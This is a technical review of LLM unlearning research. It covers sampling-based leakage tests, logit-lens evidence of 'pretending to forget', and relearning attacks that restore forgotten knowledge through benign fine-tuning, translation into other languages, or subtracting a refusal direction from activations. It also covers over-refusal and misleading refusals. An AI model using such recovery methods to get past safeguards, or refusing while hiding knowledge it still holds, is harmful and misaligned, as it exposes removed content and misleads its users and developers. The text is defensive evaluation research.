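Most unlearning tests look at a single reply, often the one made up of the most probable token at each step. Deployed models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an answer that is rare in one reply may well turn up in a hundred. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this by scoring $k$ replies to the same question and taking the highest score:

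$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big]$$

If each reply scores 1 when it reveals the answer and 0 when it doesn't, this is the probability that at least one of $k$ replies reveals it. The researchers drew $n=200$ replies per question. When $c$ of them reveal the answer, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Two revealing replies out of 200 give a leak@1 of 1% but a leak@128 of 87%.

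The table gives their results for TOFU's 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A separate language model judged whether each reply implied the true answer.

| Model | One reply | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. In the second row, a model with nothing to forget appeared to reveal 62% of the answers in 128 attempts, presumably because it guessed some of them and the judge was generous with others. A genre or a parent's occupation can be guessed in a few tries. NPO scored 0.12 above this baseline, a little under half of the 0.26 gap before unlearning. BLUR-NPO, which combines NPO with a different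 way of balancing forgetting against retention, scored below the baseline, so its score is not evidence of retained knowledge.

The researchers did not test the IDK objective, but they observed that once a model happens to produce the first token of a sensitive answer, it gives the following tokens high probabilities. Refusal training should lead to the same pattern, since it acts mainly on the first token. In the earlier invented example of a 20-token answer, training lowers only the first token's probability, to 0.015. The full answer then has a 0.8% chance of appearing in one reply and about a 66% chance of appearing at least once in 128 replies. If training lowers the first token's probability to 0.0001 instead, the chance in 128 replies is under 1%. How well a refusal holds under repeated sampling therefore depends on how far training suppresses the opening words, which a test based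 on the single most probable reply cannot measure.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also gave an NPO-trained Zephyr model a fifth option on WMDP, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and the model chose it more than 90% of the time. They took this as a sign of excessive forgetting, in which the model avoids the four real options. The weather control supports their reading and rules out counting those choices as honest admissions of ignorance.

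### Answers visible inside the model

A researcher can also look for the answer before it reaches the output. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained Llama-2 and Mistral models to forget on request. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot" if the prompt marks "Paris" as something to forget, but answer if it marks "Japan" instead. The 7-billion-parameter Llama replied "forgot" correctly in 85% of the test cases and still answered 80% of the unrelated questions.

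The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" emerged in the middle layers even when the model replied "forgot", which replaced it only in the final layer. The researchers describe this as pretending to forget.

Their summary figures are less striking than the example. They counted the layers in which the correct answer was the most probable token. By their printed formula, the main training method averaged 0.03 layers for Llama and 0.02 for Mistral on familiar kinds of TOFU question, and 0.14 and 0.26 on general world facts. When they trained only the last layer, the score was almost always zero, which they interpret as aggressive forgetting. But training the last layer cannot erase anything from the layers below it, so a zero means that the logit lens failed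 to find the answer, which the model may still contain.

The task itself also makes this result more likely. To decide whether "Paris" is relevant to a question about the Eiffel Tower, the model has to work out that the tower is in Paris, so the answer must be somewhere in the model. The IDK objective ties the refusal to the question and doesn't require the model to retrieve the answer. A model could learn to refuse everything about Carmen Montenegro on seeing her name, without retrieving her genre.

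## How answers return after further fine-tuning

The tests of masked knowledge described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. In another kind of test, researchers train the model a little further on new data and then ask the forget-set questions again. When forgotten answers return after this training, researchers call it relearning.

If the new data contain the answers, their return shows little, because the model may have learned them again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, therefore studied benign relearning, in which the new data do not contain the answers. They used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. One, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote books including *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When prompted with the first title, the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law" instead of the second. The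 researchers then fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs that mentioned *Promise by the Seine* but not *Le Petit Sultan*, and it answered *Le Petit Sultan* again.

The model was very unlikely to produce that title by chance, and the new data did not include it, so the title must have survived in the weights. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that such methods suppress content without removing it. The success rate of recovery exceeded 70% after brief unlearning and fell with longer unlearning.

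The inference is safest with a control: a model that never saw the forget set and receives the same further fine-tuning. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for image classifiers. Most unlearned classifiers regained their accuracy on forgotten images after training on the retain set alone, but the control, a classifier retrained without those images, did not. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) scores relearning the same way for knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as links between entities.

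Another experiment by Hu and colleagues shows why the control matters. They had a language model rate Zephyr-7B's answers to open questions from WMDP on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 5.9 before unlearning, 1.7 after gradient ascent and 5.2 after fine-tuning on general text about related subjects. They had no retrained model to compare with. Gradient ascent had also left Zephyr writing broken sentences, so the score may have risen partly because Zephyr became fluent again.

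### Topic or sentence form

*BLUR*, a benchmark from the same research group (an unlearning method has the same name), found that relearning works better when the new text is closer in topic to what was unlearned. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter through gradient ascent, the overlap between its answers and its original ones was 0.29. Fine-tuning on passages about Harry himself raised the overlap to 0.49, and passages about wizards and magic raised it to 0.35. Meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler left it at 0.29.

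An earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests a mechanism in which training on one half of a strong association restores the other half. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names that contained the pair "Anthony Mark", made it forget them, and then fine-tuned it on the lists cut off after "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times per list, the model produced "Anthony Mark" for every test prompt after 17 steps. With three occurrences it did so for 23% of the prompts, and with one it never did.

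They also tried less closely related text. Lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of cases. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" brought it back in only 9%, the same as gibberish, even though it contained half of the forgotten pair. The lists of women's names had the same form as the forgotten lists but did not contain the pair, so form may matter as well as association.

Yoon and colleagues argue that form is the main cause. They first object that *BLUR* measured recovery after one pass over each set of texts. The sets differed in size, so the model received more updates from some than from others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, which makes a single measurement unreliable. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the highest score, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter data, the filler restored about as much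 as the other two. *BLUR* had already reported an exception to this advantage. After a model had unlearned facts about famous people with NPO, text about car brands restored slightly more than text about films and celebrities.

Their main experiment uses TOFU's 5% task and a Llama-2-7B chat model. The targets are the questions that ask for an author's full name, such as the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date. One relearning set contains the other questions about the same authors. The second contains name questions about different authors, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa, who was born in Taipei. To measure how similar two sentences are in form, the researchers compute

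$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the targets was 0.2349 for the set about the same authors and 0.4513 for the set of name questions. The first figure is low, since even lorem ipsum scored about 0.18 against the targets in *BLUR*.

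The name questions restored far more names under gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB trains a model to match its original predictions on the retain set and depart from them on the forget set. In the table, which shows one set of results, the first two percentage columns count only replies that contain the author's exact full name, and the last uses GPT-4o as the judge.

| Fine-tuning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, name questions | Other authors, name questions (GPT-4o) |
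|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 90% |

The 5% task has only ten authors to forget, so each name accounts for ten percentage points and small changes mean little. Exact matching also seems to undercount recovery slightly.

Yoon and colleagues also tested a control model that had never been trained on the ten authors. It gave none of their names after fine-tuning on either set, so the names that came back must have been in the unlearned models' weights.

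The control also shows that the set on the same authors is a weak test of the effect of topic. The set contains the authors' names, in sentences such as one stating that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but the control model did not learn from these to answer who was born there. To do so, it would have had to use each fact in reverse. The name questions share the targets' sentence form and also give the model practice at the same task, naming an author from a few biographical details.

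Two smaller experiments, both with gradient ascent, used data other than TOFU. In the first, Llama-2-7B unlearned Harry Potter and was then fine-tuned on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday. Its scores on ten Harry Potter questions rose sharply, sometimes above their level before unlearning. Fine-tuning on passages about the Harry Potter characters had little effect, although the passages contained at least partial answers to five of the ten questions. Recovered knowledge alone cannot explain scores above the original level. Llama-2-7B is not a chat model, so practice with trivia questions would probably have improved its answers anyway.

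In the second experiment, Zephyr-7B unlearned a biology paper about two enzymes. The researchers then copied sentences from the paper and replaced the key words with nonsense, such as "caravans" for "enzymes". Training on these sentences restored almost all the lost performance in about 24 steps. Training on nonsense questions phrased like the test questions restored much less, so similarity to the forgotten text mattered more than similarity to the test. However, the altered sentences still contained an enzyme's abbreviation, so they also shared some of the paper's topic.

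### Refusal training compared with gradient ascent and NPO

Yoon and colleagues then used the name questions about other authors to compare refusal training with gradient ascent and NPO. The IDK objective and DPO stopped the model from giving the names in fewer training steps than gradient ascent and NPO did. However, the names came back almost completely within a few steps of further fine-tuning. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO also recovered names, but their success rates stayed lower throughout.

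The likely reason is that the IDK objective mainly lowers the probability of the true answer's opening words. Answers in the relearning set begin with phrases like "The author's full name is", so every example raises the probability of "The" where the model would otherwise begin a refusal. Because that probability is so low, the gradient is large. Once the model starts the answer, it can produce the name almost as easily as it could before unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of tokens throughout the answer, so relearning has to restore more of them.

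DPO has a term that lowers the true answer's probability, but in Yuan and colleagues' experiments it had much less effect than NPO, so it is unsurprising that DPO resembled the IDK objective here.

The relearning data may also have corrected over-refusal. The IDK loss that Yoon and colleagues give has no retain term, so their model may have learned to refuse to name any author. Fine-tuning on name questions would then teach it to name authors again, including the forgotten ones. Training with the answer preservation loss already includes such questions, so a model trained that way might keep more of its refusals.

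The results for SCRUB fit poorly with the division between unlearning and safety training. Yoon and colleagues class it as unlearning, but it hid the names much sooner than gradient ascent and NPO did, and further fine-tuning restored them fully. How quickly a method hides an answer may predict the answer's return better than whether the method is classed as unlearning or safety training.

Greater resistance also comes with worse performance on retained knowledge. In a related experiment by Yoon and colleagues, a model trained with gradient ascent scored only 0.10 on ROUGE for the retained authors, so some of its apparent forgetting was general damage.

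The comparison of methods covers only ten names from one benchmark. Yoon and colleagues present the result as a weakness of safety training, but they used DPO only in its unlearning form and did not test a model trained on ranked replies to a broad range of harmful and harmless requests.

### Why the wording disappears before the fact

Yoon and colleagues divide each target answer into a template and a keyword. In the answer about the author from Kuwait City, the keyword is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" and the template is the rest of the sentence. They then compare the average loss on the two parts:

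$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the wording has become less probable than the name. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. The researchers' explanation is that the target questions and answers repeat the same few patterns, while each name belongs to a single author, so the updates mostly act on the patterns. Training on similar sentences then restores the patterns, and the names return with them.

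Refusal training should also produce a high ratio. Suppose the 20-token answer in the earlier invented example has 18 template tokens and two name tokens. If refusal training lowers the first token's probability to 0.015 and leaves the others at 0.97, the average loss is 0.26 on the template and 0.03 on the name, a ratio of nearly 9.

In a more direct test, the unlearned model received the start of the answer, up to the word before the name. It completed the sentence with the correct name about 90% of the time, but was much less likely to give the name when it had to write the whole sentence. This model had undergone standard unlearning, not refusal training. Standard unlearning is meant to remove the names, but it left most of them in place, so it seems to differ from refusal training only in degree.

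The gradients help explain why some data restore answers and other data do not. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the relearning data lowers the loss on the forgotten answers by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{relearn}}$$

The new data therefore help restore the forgotten answers to the extent that they change the weights in the same direction as training on those answers would. In the unlearned models, gradients from questions about other authors' names were much closer to this direction than gradients from other questions about the same authors.

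Text on a related topic can also produce such gradients. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows in theory how this text can push a model towards replies that contain the forgotten knowledge, even if it includes none of the deleted examples. The theory covers facts learned in fine-tuning, not in the original training. Topic and sentence form may thus have the same effect, and form is unusually powerful in TOFU because its answers are repetitive.

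Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain relearning through the model's activations. They identified the directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied most on forget-set text. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Their theory gives the share reversed along direction $k$ as approximately

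$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a constant. If one direction has ten times the variance of another, the change along it also reverses ten times as fast. This may be the same effect that Yoon and colleagues describe, since wording shared by every answer would presumably create dominant directions.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned on 80% of the forget set and tested on the rest, which is a harsher test than benign relearning. RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and relearning raised it to 54.6%. When they targeted the minor directions for unlearning and combined this with two other techniques, relearning raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%. They did not test refusal training.

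### Paraphrasing the forget-set questions

Yoon and colleagues' remedy, syntactic diversification, rewrites the forget-set questions in varied forms before unlearning. For example, GPT-4o rewrote the question about the author from Kuwait City as a statement that someone born there on that date became a known author, followed by "do you know who it was?" The researchers discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. The remaining questions had an average similarity of 0.2241 to the relearning set, compared with 0.4513 for the originals. Paraphrases by the smaller Llama-3-8B worked almost as well.

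With the original questions, names returned even after long unlearning by gradient ascent, but with the paraphrases, none returned after 50 unlearning steps. The loss ratio settled near 1, and supplying the start of the answer no longer revealed the names. It is less clear why the paraphrases help, because the answers kept their old wording and the template was just as repetitive. The paraphrases also made the model forget in fewer steps, so its unlearning may have gone further by step 50. Hu and colleagues had already found that longer unlearning makes recovery harder.

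Paraphrasing reduced the damage to other answers, but much of it remained. ROUGE rose from 0.10 to 0.41 on the retained authors and from 0.26 to 0.43 on real authors. The probability of correct answers about retained authors was still only 0.06.

All these tests of paraphrasing used gradient ascent. Gu and colleagues found that refusals trained with the IDK objective often fail to carry over to new phrasings, and training on varied questions might help. But the loss would still contain no term for the name, so there is little reason to expect the name to become less probable once the answer has begun.

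### Recovering answers without further training

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, reversed refusal training without changing the weights. They translated TOFU and a pool of 100 refusals into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They used DPO on the 1% task, with refusals as the preferred replies and a loss that kept predictions on the retain set stable. A separate model scored how well each reply matched the true answer in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

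Refusals often did not carry over between languages. One Qwen2.5-7B model learned the facts in all five languages and then received refusal training only in English. Its score on English questions fell from 95 to about 7, but its score on Chinese questions fell only from 100 to 92. Its scores after the training were about 50 in German, 78 in Russian and 43 in Turkish. A user could still get most of the answers by asking in Chinese. Because the model had learned each fact separately in Chinese, this result does not show that the English training left intact a memory shared across languages.

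In models that had learned the facts in only one language, early and middle layers responded to the questions much as they had before refusal training, and most of the change was in the later layers. Xiang and colleagues took this as a sign of suppression and tried to undo it. They trained a second copy of the model to refuse questions about other authors, taken from the retain set. At each layer, they averaged the difference between that copy's activations and those of the model before refusal training. This gave a direction $g$, which they subtracted from the activations $h$ of the model under test:

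$$h\leftarrow h-\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,g$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The method recovered over half of the lost score on English questions in Qwen2.5-7B and about 90% in Gemma2-9B, while random directions recovered much less. Because $g$ came from questions about other authors, it could not have supplied the answers. The refusals seem to depend largely on a general shift in activations that leaves the facts in place. A direction calculated from English questions also recovered answers in the other languages, which fits this explanation.

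Further fine-tuning also reversed gradient ascent and NPO, so these methods had not removed the facts either. In Gemma, the best recovery scores ranged from 42% to 81% across languages for gradient ascent and from 51% to 69% for NPO. The model trained to refuse recovered the most, as in Yoon and colleagues' experiments.

The researchers chose the strength and the layers using the forget-set questions, so the recovery figures are upper estimates. An outsider would also struggle to copy the method, because calculating $g$ requires the model from before refusal training, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly.

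## Removing the knowledge first and training the refusal second

Refusal training leaves most of the knowledge in place, so a trained "I don't know" is often false. RMU damages the knowledge, but the model then tends to make up answers. Some researchers therefore use one mechanism to damage the knowledge and another to make the model say it cannot answer, which is true if the first mechanism works.

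A persistent user may get past the refusals of a model that has had only refusal training and obtain the real answer. If the model has also lost the knowledge, the user will probably get a wrong guess instead, which is bad for the user but doesn't expose what the developer wanted to remove.

### Refusal training after RMU

Gu and colleagues tried the simplest version on Zephyr-7B, using the biology part of WMDP. They applied RMU and then trained the damaged model with IDK+AP. Each pass through the data included 4,800 forget-set questions paired with refusals and 2,200 ordinary questions.

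After RMU alone, the model refused only 1.36% of the open questions about the forget set, since RMU's loss doesn't train a model to report that something is missing. Adding refusal training raised the rate to 63.41%. However, the model dropped most of its refusals when asked whether it was sure, so it refused only 26.17% of the questions both times.

The second stage also lowered the instruction-following score from 98.4% after RMU to 86.8%, and the number of correct answers to general questions from 1,597 to 1,512. On multiple-choice questions with an "I don't know" option, the model chose that option 19% of the time, but the rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across layouts of the same questions. The rate should not depend so heavily on layout if the model was choosing the option because it lacked the knowledge.

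### ReVa: moving activations towards a refusal

Gu and colleagues blamed the refusal sentences for this instability. Their alternative, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), trains the model's activations and uses no refusal sentences. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) had already moved activations towards refusal, but in a single stage, whereas ReVa starts from a model that has gone through RMU.

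Gu and colleagues next measured the model's activations when it was about to refuse. They wrote 20 questions that the model could not answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith, born in 1990, has in his brain, and instructed it to admit when it did not know. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reply and averaged them over the 20 questions to get one vector $\mathbf r$ for each layer.

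They then trained the model on the biology papers in the forget set, using the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ReVa}}=\mathbb E_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M^{(l)}(t;x)-c\,\mathbf r\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $M^{(l)}(t;x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for token $t$, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text and $c$ is a constant, set to 0.8. This is RMU's loss with the refusal vector in place of a random direction. A heavily weighted second term protects ordinary text from Wikipedia. Training takes at most 150 steps and worked best at layer 18 of 32.

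The vector is a rough measure of refusal because it is a plain average, which includes everything the 20 prompts have in common, such as the long instruction to be honest. Subtracting the average for questions the model does answer would remove much of this.

Even so, ReVa made the refusals considerably more stable:

| Training of Zephyr-7B | Refused in the first round | Refused in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
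| None | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| RMU, then IDK+AP | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% |

BLUR, the variant of RMU, treats forgetting and retention as two levels of one optimization problem. When ReVa was applied after BLUR, the model kept 98% of its refusals. It is harder to tell whether those refusals were true, because Gu and colleagues' tables don't include the WMDP accuracy of this combination. They do include it for RMU followed by ReVa, where accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 64.7% before unlearning and 25% for guessing, so most of that model's refusals were probably true.

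The model still refused less often as conversations went on. In a separate test with reworded follow-up questions, its refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. In the main test, it answered about 39% of the forget-set questions instead of refusing. Its multiple-choice accuracy was close to chance, so many of those answers were presumably made up.

On multiple-choice questions, the ReVa model chose "I don't know" 3.2% or 7.2% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and chose an irrelevant sentence in the same position 3.5% of the time. It had lost most of the knowledge but still nearly always guessed. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The refusal vector comes from the moment before an open-ended reply, so it may have little effect on which letter the model chooses.

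Without RMU, ReVa made the original model refuse only 2.4% of the questions and left its accuracy at 64.7%. ReVa therefore removes no knowledge by itself, and its refusals depend on the damage RMU does first. One possible reason is that RMU gives biology text unusual activations, which ReVa can easily tie to refusal, but the experiments do not test this.

ReVa also trains faster than IDK+AP, taking 5.91 minutes on two GPUs compared with 210.66 minutes. Most of the difference arises because IDK+AP makes several passes over thousands of question-answer pairs. After unlearning with ReVa, the model answered 1,592 general questions correctly, almost the same number as before, and its instruction-following score was 94.6%.

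But training towards a meaningful direction can have side effects. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made Zephyr unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material while pushing its activations towards positive sentiment. The model then recognised only 44% of negative film reviews as negative, down from 82.5%. With a random direction, it still recognised 77%. Film reviews are unrelated to the forget set, so the effect of the chosen direction had spread well beyond it. Dang and colleagues could shift refusal in the same way, which suggests that a refusal vector could cause over-refusal. ReVa's score on general questions shows no sign of this, but a developer would need to check for it.

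Gu and colleagues state that they did not study relearning extensively. This is a serious gap, because the refusals are true only as long as RMU's damage lasts. Xiao and colleagues trained another model further after RMU and restored most of the accuracy it had lost. If further training also restored the knowledge here but left the refusals in place, the refusals would again mask knowledge the model has.

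### Distinguishable Deletion: erasing with an energy score

In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang and colleagues also separate the two jobs, but they leave the refusal to a filter that runs after the model has written its answer. Both the training and the filter use a quantity called free energy. If $z_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ at some position, the free energy there is

$$E=-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

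The energy is low when at least one token has a high score, and high when every score is low. Yang and colleagues take low energy as a sign that the model has an answer ready.

Training raises the energy on forget-set answers and keeps it low on retained ones:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\sum_i\max(m_u^i-E_i,0)^2+\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\sum_j\max(E_j-m_r^j,0)^2$$

The margins $m_u$ and $m_r$ come from the original model. Yang and colleagues recompute the energy using only the lower-scoring half of the vocabulary to get $m_u$, and only the upper half to get $m_r$. Once a forget-set token passes its margin, its term is zero and no longer affects training. The last term in the objective is an ordinary loss on retained answers.

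Gradient ascent targets the true answer, whereas the energy loss raises $E$, which lowers the score of whichever tokens the model currently favours, true or false. This is because the derivative of $E$ with respect to a token's score $z_v$ is $-p_v$, where $p_v$ is the token's probability.

The filter averages the five highest token energies in a finished answer. If the average exceeds a threshold halfway between the two average margins, the program replaces the answer with a stock refusal.

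Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge because it can change without affecting the model's answers. Subtracting 10 from every token's score raises the energy by 10 but leaves every probability unchanged, so a model could in principle satisfy the energy loss on forget-set text this way and still answer as before. Yao (2026) similarly warns in *H2DF* that training the loss on forget-set examples into the range seen for unfamiliar text does not guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

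Other measures suggest that the model did not take this shortcut. After a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned a tenth of TOFU, it gave paraphrases of the true answers an average probability of 0.003. On WMDP, Zephyr's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 25.7% in biology and from 39.2% to 27.4% in cybersecurity. Its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 52.6%, while Li and colleagues reported a loss of only one point for RMU. RMU scored even lower in Yang and colleagues' comparison, at 49.4%, but they had tuned it to forget more.

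The filter cleanly separated TOFU's forget-set questions from the retained ones. In an ablation on the 5% task, the lowest energy for any forget-set example was −15.6 and the highest for any retained example was −23.9, with the threshold at −20.6. Both groups were used in training, though, so the gap doesn't show how often the filter would block answers on other subjects.

GPT-4o rated the method's replies to forget-set questions at about 8.7 out of 10 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 7.3 for DPO and 0.3 for RMU. These ratings are weak evidence of unlearning, because the scoring instructions reward refusals that relate to the question, and the stock refusals repeat the user's question.

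Those refusals also don't say "I don't know". Most cite copyright, privacy or company policy. In one example, a user asks what Hina Ameen's parents do for a living, and the reply says that handling the question "would violate established safeguards". If the erasure worked, such a reply is misleading because it implies the model has the answer and is withholding it. A developer could fix this by rewriting the templates.

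Anyone who has the model's weights can run it without the filter, so only the erasure would protect the content. In recovery tests, adversarial prompts and questions in French brought back very little. A pass of further training on the forgotten Harry Potter text brought back more, raising verbatim recall from 0 to 13 and factual recall from 0 to 16, on scales where the original model scored 99.6 and 58.3. The five other methods tested ended at 28 or more for verbatim recall and 30 or more for factual recall. Some return was inevitable because the training text contained what the model had forgotten, but a slower return is still useful to a developer.

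### Separate losses in models that read images

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* trains forgetting and refusal at the same time, using forget-aware self-distillation (FASD). The test data consist of invented people, each with a face photograph and a biography.

The first loss acts only on the words that carry the fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", these are "Jasper Norwood". For each such token, let $\rho_t$ be the change in its log-probability since before training, given the correct words that precede it. The loss is

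$$\mathcal L_{\text{span}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E\sum_{t\in\mathcal S}\log\sigma(-\beta\rho_t)$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of those tokens. This is NPO applied token by token. It supplies the term for the true answer that the IDK objective lacks, and its push on a name doesn't fade just because the opening words of the answer have become improbable.

The second loss teaches the refusal. As in the method's loss on retained questions, the model writes its own replies and training pulls them towards the predictions of a frozen copy. The copy's prompt now includes an instruction that it knows nothing about the person, whereas for retained questions it includes the right answer. If a reply already contains "Jasper", the copy may well predict "Norwood", and training would then teach the model the name again. The researchers therefore set the probability of such tokens to zero in the copy's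 predictions and rescale the other probabilities.

The researchers compared FASD with two controls that leave the weights of the original Qwen3-VL-8B unchanged. One adds an instruction to reply "I don't know", and the other adds a refusal direction to the activations. They then made each model choose one of four answers, with no option to refuse.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Replied "I don't know" | Correct when forced to choose |
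|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 64.2% |
| Instruction to refuse | 100% | 43.3% |
| Refusal direction | 92.5% | 45.8% |
| FASD | 70.0% | 15.8% |

The controls, whose weights had not changed, refused more often than FASD did and still chose the right answer far more often than chance. A high refusal rate therefore isn't evidence of forgetting.

The controls also show a problem with the forced-choice test. Their accuracy fell by about 20 points even though they kept all the knowledge, presumably because their tendency to refuse interfered with choosing a letter. The same interference may explain some of FASD's lower score.

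If a model scores below the 25% expected from guessing because it systematically avoids the right answer, its choices still contain information about that answer. The researchers checked for this by rotating the order of the options, and average accuracy was then 27.7%, compared with 56.0% before unlearning. Always picking the model's second, third or last choice gave no significant advantage either, so at least on this test, the answers could no longer be inferred from the model's choices.

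Removing one part of the training at a time gave a less tidy picture:

| Version of FASD | Correct when forced to choose | Quality of refusals (0–5) | Retained questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15.8% | 4.42 | 1.2% |
| Without the loss on the fact | 50.0% | 4.10 | 0.5% |
| Without the refusal loss | 58.3% | 1.09 | 0% |
| Without masking the answer | 21.7% | 4.50 | 0.4% |
| Without the retain loss | 8.3% | 5.00 | 100% |

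As expected, the model still retained many of the answers with only the refusal loss on the forget set. But the loss on the fact did even less by itself, lowering forced-choice accuracy only from 64.2% to 58.3%. Combining the two losses produced the large drop. They are therefore less independent than the paper's title suggests, and the researchers do not explain why they work so much better together.

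The forgetting also carried over poorly to new material about the same people. Ordinary multiple-choice accuracy, which counts a refusal as wrong, fell from 61.7% to 5.0% on the forget set, but only from 60.8% to 40.0% on a test set with reworded questions and altered photographs. In a separate test, accuracy stayed below 4% when only the questions were reworded, so the altered photographs are the more likely cause of the higher accuracy. The model may have learned to refuse particular pictures more than particular people. Other changes to the prompt did not recover the answers either, but the researchers did not test further fine-tuning.

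### How much the refusal adds

These studies evaluate their main results using chance accuracy, energy margins or low answer probabilities, and none compares those results with a model that never saw the forget set. These measures can show that a model has lost much of its access to the content, but a developer who must prove deletion to a regulator would need more, including evidence that the answers do not return after benign relearning.

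The benefit to ordinary users is easier to establish. After RMU alone, the model invents facts about biology. With refusal training added, users get a warning in more than half of those cases, which is useful even if the erasure is incomplete.

The drawback is that later training may undo either step without undoing the other. Measuring only the refusal rate would miss knowledge that had returned while the model still refused, so a developer would have to test for both the knowledge and the refusal after each update to the model.

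## Training abstention by relabelling questions the model gets wrong

Abstention training starts with questions for which "I don't know" is already true, or close to it. In unlearning, the same reply is true only if another step has damaged the model's knowledge. To find questions for abstention training, the developer asks the model every question in a training set and picks out those it answers wrongly or inconsistently. The developer then replaces the answers to those questions with an admission of ignorance, or adds one after them, and fine-tunes the model on the result in the ordinary way. The refusals should then carry over to questions outside the training set.

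### R-Tuning

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) blamed many false answers on ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data often contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, and because the loss rewards answering every question, the model learns to guess.

In R-Tuning, the pre-trained model first answers each training question once. An open question counts as certain if the first few tokens of the reply contain the correct answer. A multiple-choice question counts as certain if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. All other questions count as uncertain.

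The main version then keeps the correct answer to every question and adds a prompt after it: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The training text continues with "I am sure" for questions labelled certain and "I am unsure" for those labelled uncertain. The loss covers both the answer and the statement of confidence. In use, the model writes an answer, the program adds the same prompt, and the model continues with a statement of confidence. This version has no placeholder because the model always answers.

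A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 placeholder expressions and leaves the certain questions unchanged. The IDK objective relabels data in the same way, and the certain questions correspond to its retain set. Some of the expressions are false in a new way, because they describe the world rather than what the model knows. For example, when asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, the trained model replied that it is impossible to know, although the answer is Paris.

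Zhang and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and separately on MMLU. They also trained on a mixture of these two and three more datasets, which involve checking claims against evidence and answering questions from documents. The table shows R-Tuning-R's results on new questions from the same subjects as the training data. The last column is the product of the two before it.

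| Test and model | Original accuracy | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning-R: answered | Accuracy on those | Correct, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 7B | 37.8% | 63.7% | 44.1% | 86.0% | 37.9% |
| ParaRel, 13B | 41.5% | 66.5% | 44.0% | 87.1% | 38.3% |
| MMLU, 7B | 26.8% | 33.3% | 9.6% | 46.4% | 4.4% |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.4% | 43.0% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 24.4% |

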